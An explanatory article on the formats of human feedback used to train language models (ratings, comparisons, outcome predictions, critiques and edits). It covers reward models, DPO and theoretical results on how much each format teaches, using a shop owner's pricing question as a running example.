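# Ratings, outcome predictions, critiques and edits as human feedback for training AI

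## The formats of feedback and how a model is trained on each

Training from human feedback means changing an AI system in response to what people think of its outputs. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Such a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, but a model that does this well may still answer a question badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting web text is a different objective from being useful and safe for the person asking. Developers therefore add later rounds of training in which people judge, correct or rewrite the model's answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model learns to predict people's judgements, and the assistant is then trained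 to give answers that this model predicts people will judge favourably.

*Bridging the Gap*, a survey of the field by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a result such as a number, an ordering, a sentence or a correction. The format of the result limits how a developer can use it.

In an invented example, a shop owner asks an assistant whether she should raise her prices by 10%, and the assistant answers, "Raise all your prices by 10% next month." An evaluator is whoever gives the feedback, which could be a paid annotator, an expert, the owner herself or a model standing in for one of them. Here is what an evaluator might give in each format.

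| Format | Definition | In the shop owner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score for one output on its own | 5 out of 7 |
| Comparison | A judgement that one of two outputs is better | A second answer, "Try it on half your products first", is better |
| Outcome prediction | A forecast of what will happen if someone acts on the output | 70% chance that profit is higher in three months if she follows the advice, 55% if she does not |
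| Hindsight feedback | A judgement made after seeing a real or simulated outcome | Three months later profit is up, and she gives the advice 6 out of 7 |
| Critique | A written statement of what is wrong or right in the output | "This ignores the cheaper shop across the street, which sells everything you do except coffee" |
| Edit | A changed version of the output | "Raise your coffee prices by 10% next month." |

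A comparison is ordinal feedback because it shows which of two answers is better. A rating is cardinal, at least in principle, because it also shows how much better one answer is than another. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two levels.

The prediction and the hindsight judgement both concern consequences, but they differ in what the evaluator has seen. Together, the two forecasts imply that the advice adds 15 percentage points to the owner's chances. Three months later, she knows what happened after she raised her prices, but not what her profit would have been had she left them alone. Nobody can observe that counterfactual outcome for the same shop in the same months.

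### Scores and the reward model

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer and $s$ for the evaluator's score. A reward model $r$ takes $x$ and $y$ and returns one number. In practice it is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single value. The plainest way to fit it to ratings is regression, which penalises the squared gap between prediction and score:

$$L_{\text{score}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

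If the reward model predicts 6.2 for the advice to the shop owner and the evaluator gave 5, the loss is 1.44, and a training step moves the prediction towards 5. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the reward model can be a classifier that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up. The same training method works for hindsight ratings. In this example, the evaluator would rate the advice three months later and give it a 6 instead of a 5.

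Reward models exist because people are slow and the later training needs an enormous number of judgements. Once the reward model can stand in for the evaluator, the assistant (written $\pi$, for the probabilities it assigns to possible answers) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

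where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the assistant as it was before this stage and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new answers have drifted from the old ones. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the assistant near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the assistant from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

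### Comparisons: the Bradley–Terry loss and DPO

A comparison contains no score to regress on. The usual way round this is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward and that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

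Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "Try it on half your products first" and 0.4 to the original advice. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers the cautious answer is about 69%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what the evaluator actually chose. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

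Here the loss is 0.37 if the evaluator did prefer the cautious answer, and 1.17 if she preferred the original.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the shop owner's question leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone can't reveal whether both answers were good or both were terrible. The formula also implies that evaluators almost never err when the gap is wide, which is optimistic because people get tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Where evaluators also record how strongly they prefer an answer, a developer can subtract a margin from the difference inside $\sigma$, so that a strong preference forces the two rewards further apart. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning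 for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces this variant to UltraRM and the reward models of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the assistant on the same pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. The reinforcement learning objective above has an exact solution, in which the best assistant $\pi^*$ takes the old probabilities and reweights them by reward:

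$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But training never needs it. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that an assistant gives answer $y$ to this question, divided by the probability of the same answer under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and write $\rho^*$ for that ratio in the best assistant. Solving the equation for the reward gives

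$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the assistant itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The step is larger when the model's current probabilities imply the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

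### Target texts and the three uses of an edit

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of these methods. Given a text that the assistant ought to have written, training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The target in SFT can be a demonstration that a person wrote from scratch or a model output that evaluators liked. Developers can use ratings and comparisons to filter model outputs and keep the good ones. Fernandes and colleagues note that this method discards the outputs people disliked, which may contain useful information.

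An edit can be used for all three kinds of training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options. For example, the shop owner might change "Raise all your prices by 10% next month" to "Raise your coffee prices by 10% next month".

One way to train on an edit is to use the edited text as the target in the SFT loss and ignore the original. This makes sense if the edited text is close to the best answer, but people often fix only the worst fault and leave the rest.

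An edit can be treated as a preference pair, with the edited text as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$, so DPO applies directly. This makes a weaker assumption, only that the edited text is better than the original. Jiang and colleagues therefore class editing as a special case of comparison. Misra and colleagues stress that it is a slightly unusual one, because a person wrote one of the two answers, whereas the model generates both in ordinary preference data.

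An edit can be reduced to a single number, a cost $c$, using the edit distance (Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, the owner's edit has a distance of 2 from the 8-word original, or 0.25 after dividing by length. A model $f$ learns to predict the cost with the same squared error as before, $(f(x,y) - c)^2$, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant towards answers that people will edit less. Misra and colleagues analyse this method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was difficult to implement.

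Edit distance is also the crudest way to interpret an edit. Changing "10%" to "1%" has a distance of one word but drastically changes the advice, while softening the tone might take six words and change nothing she would do. An advantage of edit distance is that it can still be computed when the owner leaves an answer untouched. Such an answer gives a distance of zero and a target text, but no preference pair.

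### Critiques and predictions need converting

None of these losses can directly use a written critique such as "This ignores the cheaper shop across the street". *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) rates free-form language as more informative than scores or rankings, but notes that fitting it into the RLHF pipeline is not straightforward. Most solutions first use a model to turn the critique into something else.

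Critiques are usually converted into revisions for training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model receives its first answer together with the critique and writes several improved versions. A scoring function picks the version that best takes the critique into account, and the model is trained on it with SFT. In the shop owner's case, the model's revision might advise raising only the price of coffee, much as her own edit did. The quality of the revision depends on how well the model understands the critique. In that paper's test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time. Current models revise text far better than these older ones, but their revisions still depend on how well they understand the critique.

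A revision can also supply preference pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and gave their reasons. The model then revised those passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one as the preferred response.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods that use critiques in training to improve a model's first attempt at an answer, when it has no critique to read. One method takes the answer the model wrote after reading a critique and trains the model to produce it from the question alone. The other trains the model to predict the critique itself, without using a revised answer. Critiques are rarely used as training targets without first being converted into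 another form.

Critiques can improve the model that judges answers as well as the assistant. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before its verdict. Some systems use critiques without changing the model's parameters. The overview of the field in *More Than a Score* (2026) describes methods that revise an answer on the spot or store written reflections for the next attempt.

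An outcome prediction is already a number, so it converts more easily. The developer can use the 70% as a score and regress on it, with or without subtracting the 55% first. If "not following" means keeping prices where they are, the 55% is the same for every answer to this owner's question, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that a shift depending only on the question doesn't change which assistant is best under the RLHF objective. Anyone who wants to know whether the advice helped still needs the 55%.

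The alternative is to train a forecaster, a model that takes the question and the advice and outputs a probability of success. Its training labels can be evaluators' forecasts or, once they are known, the actual outcomes. The forecaster can then replace the reward model in RLHF.

Evaluators find it hard to judge an output by its consequences. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The annotators knew little about where an answer would end up, so they had to speculate too much about how people would use it. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content. An evaluator who knows the shop where an answer will be used can judge its consequences better, but still has to speculate.

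### Why comparisons became the usual format

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. People can recognise a decent backflip even if they can't score it precisely, so evaluators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The agent learned to backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

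Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. But they also tested the two losses using feedback from a program that knew the true reward, instead of from people. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than regression on the true scores. On Atari games, neither format won consistently. The scores in this test were perfect, so human inconsistency can't explain the robotics result. They suggest that regression was hard on the robotics tasks because the size of rewards varied widely. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, which removed that difficulty. So part of the early case for comparisons depended on rewards varying widely, and it may not apply to a 7-point scale, where scores can't vary much.

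*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to language models, with evaluators choosing the best of four continuations of a text. According to a footnote, people had struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and comparisons were "almost as useful" in synthetic tests. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied pairwise choices to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings of four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons, while the evaluator reads the prompt only once. The annotators also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. DPO, introduced in 2023, also trains on pairs, which gave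 developers another reason to collect them.

Training on rankings is still common practice, with ratings often kept as metadata, according to Lambert's *Preference Data* (2026 text), a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Many annotation interfaces ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but in the 8-step case Lambert describes, as in other work, the developers reduced the reply to a binary choice before training the reward model. Even data that begins as ratings can be turned into pairs. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the highest-rated answer to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Consumer products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and some algorithms train on these directly.

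CH-Wang and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use a language model's preferences in place of human ones. Lambert writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

### Teaching, cost and checking

Comparisons became the usual format because they are convenient and consistent, but they may not be the best feedback to ask for. That depends on how much a model can learn from the feedback, what it costs to collect, and how well people can check that it is right. A format can do well on one of these and badly on another.

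A single comparison gives the model at most one bit of information, while a critique can name the fault. Evaluators in Christiano and colleagues' experiments needed three to five seconds per choice, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparisons of long answers from a modern assistant are more expensive, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Edits can be nearly free when users make them for their own purposes.

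The shop owner's edit teaches a good deal and cost the developer nothing, but no later event will show that raising only the coffee price was better than raising everything, because she can do only one of the two. Later events can't settle whether ratings, comparisons and critiques were right either. A second evaluator may agree with the first, and both may be wrong about the shop. The 70% forecast teaches little by itself, but it can be tested across many shops that took such advice, since profit should rise in about 70% of them. The 55% forecasts for the option those shops didn't take remain untested.

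## How much each format can teach, in theory

Before getting any feedback, a learner can't tell what the shop owner wants. She might care only about profit, or she might give up some profit to keep her regular customers happy. Each piece of feedback makes some of these possibilities less likely or rules them out. One way to measure how much a format can teach is by how fast it narrows the possibilities.

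### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe almost every format with one formula. They write about robots, which can learn from people who compare two routes, demonstrate a route, push the robot's arm or switch it off, but the formula applies to text as well. It treats the person as choosing one option $c$ from a set $C$ of things she could have done. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour. This step is necessary because a reward function can score an answer but can't score a click or a complaint. The person then tends to choose options with higher reward:

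$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The constant $b$ sets how reliably she chooses the best option. At $b=0$ she chooses at random, and when $b$ is very large she almost always chooses the best one. If she is choosing between two answers and $b=1$, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 again give a 69% chance of choosing the better answer.

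The formats differ in the options a person chooses from and in their grounding, meaning the behaviours each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues interpret reward and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. A thumbs-down then means that an answer was worse than the evaluator expected, and someone who expected less might have given the same answer a thumbs-up. An instruction in words stands for all the behaviours that fit it, and its reward is the average of their rewards. The critique "This ignores the cheaper shop across the street" could similarly stand for every answer that takes the other shop into account.

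An edit can plausibly be read as a choice from either of two sets of options. If the options are only the original and the edited text, the edit is an ordinary comparison. If they are all the edits the owner could have made, then "Raise your coffee prices by 10% next month" also beats "Raise your coffee prices by 5% next month" and thousands of other versions. A learner gets far more information from the larger set, but the owner may never have considered 5%. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit sets like this are risky because nobody observes which options the person had in mind.

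To see what one comparison rules out, suppose that her reward for a piece of advice depends on profit and customers' goodwill, with unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{profit} + w_2 \cdot \text{goodwill}$$

Suppose that raising all prices scores 3 on profit and −2 on goodwill, while trying the increase on half the products scores 2 and −1. If she prefers the cautious answer and makes no mistakes, then $2w_1 - w_2 \ge 3w_1 - 2w_2$, which simplifies to $w_2 \ge w_1$. Each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. The line $w_1 = w_2$ runs through the origin and cuts the plane in half, and her choice eliminates one half. The same holds for any number of weights, as long as the reward is a weighted sum.

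Ten comparisons that each halved the remaining possibilities would reduce them to about a thousandth. In practice many comparisons do less. If the owner next chose between two answers that also traded one point of profit for one of goodwill, the choice would divide the possibilities in the same place as before and eliminate none. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A choice between two routes that both reach the goal teaches the robot about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstrated route teaches it about both, because the person could have demonstrated a route that stopped short of the goal.

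Evaluators also make mistakes, so a learner should lower the probability of the half of the reward functions that favor the rejected option without ruling them out. If the evaluator's choice had a 69% chance under one reward function and a 31% chance under another, seeing that choice multiplies the odds of the first function over the second by about 2.2.

### Learning from written feedback

A comparison has two possible replies, so on average it can at best halve the possibilities, while a written reply can rule out many more. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this advantage in a setting where a learner makes repeated attempts, reads text feedback on each one and never sees its reward.

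The learner begins with a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem completely enough to determine the reward of every possible attempt. A hypothesis verifier checks each one against the feedback and returns a penalty of 0 if the two are consistent and a positive penalty, up to 1, if they conflict. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test in programming. A false hypothesis can still pass if the feedback so far doesn't contradict it.

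For example, the code of a combination lock can be a solution with $L = 5$ steps and $S = 10$ possibilities for each step, which gives $S^L = 100{,}000$ possible codes. The correct code is 48213, and the learner tries 48719. The table shows how many codes the verifier would not rule out after each kind of reply, and the complexity that Xu and colleagues derive for each kind.

| Reply to 48719 | Codes still possible | Complexity, up to constants | With $S=10$, $L=5$ |
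|---|---|---|---|
| The lock doesn't open | 99,999 | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| The third digit is the first wrong one | 900 | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| The third digit is the first wrong one, and it should be 2 | 100 | $L$ | 5 |
| The code is 48213 | 1 | constant | 1 |

In the shop owner's example, saying "The lock doesn't open" is a thumbs-down, naming the wrong digit is a critique, correcting that digit is a partial edit, and giving the code is a full rewrite.

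The complexity in the table is the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest list of attempts in which, for each attempt, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier attempts but disagree about the reward of that one. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few attempts determines the reward of all the others.

The four results are easy to check on the lock. A learner who is told only that the lock stayed shut may have to try every code. A learner who is told the position of the first wrong digit can settle the digits from left to right. Each of the five digits takes at most nine wrong guesses, so at most 45 attempts fail. If the learner is also told the correct digit for that position, each failure settles at least one digit, so at most five attempts fail. If the learner is told the whole code after a failure, only one attempt can fail.

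Marking every mistake gives even more information than marking only the first. If the reply to 48719 were "The third and fifth digits are wrong", only 81 codes would remain. At most nine attempts could fail, however long the code was, because each attempt tests all the digits at once. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for strings of 0s and 1s, where marking every wrong digit reveals the whole string after one attempt. This is a reason to ask annotators to mark all the faulty passages in an answer.

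The gap between 100,000 and 50 attempts depends on the reward being all or nothing. If the evaluator scored each code by how many digits were right, the learner could change one digit at a time and see whether the score rose or fell, and about 40 attempts would be enough. A plain rating can therefore teach nearly as much as a critique when it gives credit for partial success. In the all-or-nothing case, comparisons have the same weakness as the thumbs-down, because a choice between two wrong codes contains no information. Mathematical proofs and computer programs often resemble the lock, because one bad step can make the whole thing fail. Advice to a shop owner usually doesn't resemble it, and may have no identifiable first mistake.

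Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards when the feedback is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if the verifier can use it to distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards for an attempt. A critique that comments only on an answer's spelling fails this condition if the reward depends on whether the answer's advice works.

### When the feedback is wrong

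These guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers. The learner must also know what reward each hypothesis implies and be able to interpret the feedback, which here means having a working verifier. The most demanding assumption is that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis fits better than the true one on average over the feedback an attempt could receive.

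This assumption can be relaxed to allow a good deal of random error. If an evaluator occasionally names the wrong digit, her errors will mostly average out. But if she is always wrongly convinced that the code starts with 7, she will lead the learner away from the right code no matter how many times she replies. Critiques of the shop owner's advice will be biased in this way if every evaluator wrongly believes that small shops lose customers whenever they raise prices.

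Mistakes in informative feedback can also do harm in more cases. A false "The lock doesn't open" rules out the right code only if the learner has just tried it. A false "The first digit is wrong" rules out the right code after any of the 10,000 attempts that share its first digit.

Xu and colleagues estimate how much a biased verifier can add to a learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with making the best possible attempt every time. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If those all agree on a best attempt, HELiX makes it. Otherwise, it makes the attempt that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. The bound on its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But if the true hypothesis can fit the feedback worse than the best-fitting one by an average penalty of up to $\Delta$,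 the bound gains a loss of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round that doesn't shrink with more rounds. With $\Delta = 0.01$, that is around 0.1 per round on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The experiments in the paper test HELiX but not the ranking of formats. A language model using HELiX scored higher at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned about one move at a time. Both received the same feedback, and a game program's reports of hits and misses are never biased.

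### What unlimited comparisons can settle

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks comparisons above richer kinds of feedback. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner. Here the teacher knows the true reward, which is again a weighted sum, and gives error-free feedback to a simulated robot. Each piece of feedback makes one or more of the cuts described above. The ambiguity is the volume that remains, and a small volume means the learner has little doubt about the reward.

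If a teacher can give unlimited feedback in one format, comparisons provably leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A correction here means an improved version of what the robot did, so it corresponds to an edit.

The proof depends on which pairs of behaviours each format can put in order. A demonstration shows that the best route beats others from the same starting point, but not which of two mediocre routes is better. A correction compares two routes from the same starting point. An emergency stop compares stopping with carrying on along the same route. Comparisons can pair any two routes, including routes from different starting points, so the full set of comparisons includes every ordering that the other formats can provide. Comparisons therefore can't do worse. To show that they do strictly better, Larian and colleagues assume that at least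 one comparison gives an ordering that the other format can't imply. For corrections, this requires at least two starting points.

For a chat assistant, the starting point is the prompt. Ordinary preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt, has no advantage over corrections in this analysis, because both compare behaviours from one starting point. To get the advantage, evaluators would have to compare answers to different prompts, judging which answer is better for its own prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to one prompt. It also proves that, if scores follow a normal distribution for each prompt, pairs from different prompts differ more in reward on average, which makes them easier to order correctly.

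Pairs like these would also reveal a constant added to the reward of every answer to one prompt, which ordinary comparisons can't detect. DPO in its usual form can't use such pairs, because the $Z(x)$ terms cancel only when both answers belong to the same prompt. It is also unclear how consistently people could judge whether a piece of pricing advice is better than a poem.

Assuming unlimited feedback is unrealistic, since 1,000 answers already make 499,500 pairs to compare. Larian and colleagues therefore also simulated small budgets in one grid world. With five pieces of feedback in each format, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because a single demonstration shows the best action at every point along the route and so adds many constraints at once. Comparisons became about as good as demonstrations after 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and emergency stops still left a lot of ambiguity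 after 20.

The choice of which pairs to compare also mattered. In another simulated world, where the robot had to avoid lava, randomly chosen comparisons did worse than randomly chosen emergency stops. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### Finding a good answer and knowing the reward

Xu and colleagues' ranking favours rich written feedback, and Larian and colleagues' ranking favours comparisons. The two rankings are compatible because Xu and colleagues' lock example measures how fast a learner finds a good answer, while Larian and colleagues' ambiguity measures how well the learner knows the reward of every answer, including bad ones.

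The two goals coincide for the lock, since anyone who knows the code also knows the reward of every attempt. They are separate for the shop owner, whose edit supplies a good answer at once but doesn't show whether she would prefer raising all prices by 2% to leaving them alone. Asking her to compare those two answers would show this, although neither may be the best advice.

Xu and colleagues give an extreme case of the same split. If the feedback always names the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem after one reply. So a high dimension doesn't prove that a good answer is hard to find. Xu and colleagues leave open how to measure that difficulty.

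An edit is the better choice for someone who wants one good answer. Ambiguity matters more to a developer training a reward model, because the model will score answers to questions on which nobody gave feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in ways that matter in another. If none of the coffee shop owner's questions involves safety, more edits from her shop may never reveal how she would weigh profit against safety.

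The two analyses also agree more than their headline results suggest. With five pieces of feedback, the demonstration beats the comparison in the grid world, just as showing the code beats every other reply for the lock. Comparisons do better only when they are numerous, freely chosen and free of errors. The machine-teaching results don't cover written critiques, so they can't show that comparisons would beat a critique even under those conditions.

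### Noisy scores

Ratings seem to have an advantage over comparisons. Anyone with scores for two answers can work out which is better, but nobody can recover the scores from the comparison alone. Under the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory, processing data can't add information, so it seems to follow that comparisons can never teach more than scores.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains why this argument fails with people. The argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each one and reporting which score is higher. If people compare them directly instead, their comparisons can contain less error than their scores.

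They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, using seven tasks with 100 workers each. The workers either gave numbers or made comparisons, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later and fuller analysis, workers who directly compared the areas of circles were wrong 6% of the time, while comparisons derived from numerical estimates were wrong 17% of the time. Direct comparison had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, though in some the gap was only two or three percentage points. The exception was rating advertising taglines, which has no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreement between workers as error. Comparisons were also faster in all seven tasks.

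Lower error per judgement doesn't settle the matter, because each comparison contains at most one bit. Suppose there are $d$ items to evaluate and the budget allows $n$ judgements, spread evenly. Let $v_s$ be the variance of the noise in a score and $v_c$ the variance of the noise in a comparison. The best possible method, judged by its worst case, then has an average squared error per item of

$$E_{\text{scores}} = v_s\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad k_1\, v_c\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; k_2\, v_c\,\frac{d}{n}$$

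where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on how widely the items vary in quality relative to the noise. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. Buying more judgements therefore doesn't change which format wins. Comparisons win if $v_s$ is greater than $k_2 v_c$, and scores win if $v_s$ is less than $k_1 v_c$.

With the constants in the 2014 paper, item quality between −1 and 1, and comparison noise of variance 1, the thresholds are about 10,000 for $k_2$ and 0.00002 for $k_1$. Nearly every realistic case falls between them, where the theorem doesn't determine which format is better. Shah and colleagues suggest instead collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

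Their own data show why this is worth doing. They estimated the true values for three tasks from the judgements of five workers in each format. Comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and a lower error for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For counting spelling mistakes, where scores were almost as reliable as comparisons, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was well within the margin of error. Comparisons ranked the items more accurately on all three tasks.

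### Miscalibrated scores

Averaging many judgements cancels out noise but doesn't correct miscalibration, where evaluators use the rating scale differently. One evaluator may give good advice a 6 and another a 4. If the generous evaluator rates one answer and the strict evaluator rates a better one, the worse answer can get the higher score. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers.

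A single evaluator can also use a scale unevenly. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings that put answers in the right order on average but distort the distances between them. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a question, gives one answer and receives a reward for that answer alone. In this paper, the learner has to rely on a fixed set of past judgements.

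In their example, an evaluator's average rating is the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two poor answers with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.03. If the noise stayed the same, it would take about 11 times as many ratings to tell the answers apart.

Ji and colleagues prove that this distortion can slow learning even when the data cover every answer evenly. The loss from choosing worse answers may then fall only as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model without distortion, the loss falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 4 times as much. But the bound for comparisons contains a large constant. With 100 question-answer pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, one factor in that constant is about 22,000, so the faster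 rate guarantees little on a small dataset.

Ratings can fail completely when some answers have few of them. A cautious algorithm subtracts a penalty from the average rating of any such answer, in case the average is high by chance. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which the noise produces extreme ratings so often that the usual penalty is too small. A poor answer with a few lucky ratings can then beat the best one, and the expected loss stays above a fixed level however large the dataset is. An algorithm designed for the exact shape of the noise could avoid this, but developers rarely know that shape.

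The advantage of comparisons reverses if the same distortion affects both formats. Ji and colleagues show this for one question with two answers. They assume that an evaluator's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to her distorted rewards instead of the true ones. If $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better answer with the same confidence, and $v$ is the variance of the rating noise, then

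$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < \frac{v}{4}$$

Ratings therefore need fewer judgements whenever $v$ is 4 or less. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so they would need less than a sixteenth as many judgements as comparisons would.

The result is so lopsided partly because of how the theorem models comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards between 0 and 1, an evaluator has at most a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, even when one answer is perfect and the other worthless. Real evaluators can do much better on easy pairs, as the workers who compared circles did. The theorem shows that comparisons have no automatic advantage, but its factor of 16 is a poor guide to how many labels a developer should buy.

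Ji and colleagues also argue that people's comparisons are probably less biased and less noisy than their ratings, because comparisons have worked better in practice. That is plausible and fits the Mechanical Turk results, but the popularity of comparisons is weak evidence for it, since developers also chose them for convenience.

None of these theorems treats outcome predictions as a separate format. A forecast of 70% is a score, so noise and distortion affect it as they affect a rating. Its one advantage is that its scale has a fixed meaning. If one evaluator's 70% forecasts come true half the time and another's come true 80% of the time, a developer can correct both before pooling them.

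## How feedback can be checked when only one outcome is observed

A developer can correct an evaluator's forecasts only by comparing them with outcomes, and can observe outcomes only for the actions people actually took. Ratings, comparisons, critiques and edits have the same problem, though it is less obvious. For example, advice helps a shop owner only if it leads to a better result than what she would otherwise have done, and only one of those two results can be observed.

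### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes, the results that one case would have under each possible action. In the notation of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, $Y_t(u)$ is the result for shop $u$ if she raises her prices (the treatment), and $Y_c(u)$ is the result if she leaves them alone (the control). Let each be 1 if profit is higher after three months and 0 if it isn't. The effect of the advice on her shop is

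$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

An effect of 1 means that the shop's profit rose only because the owner followed the advice, 0 means that following it made no difference, and −1 means that following it prevented a rise. No one can observe the same shop both with and without the advice, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

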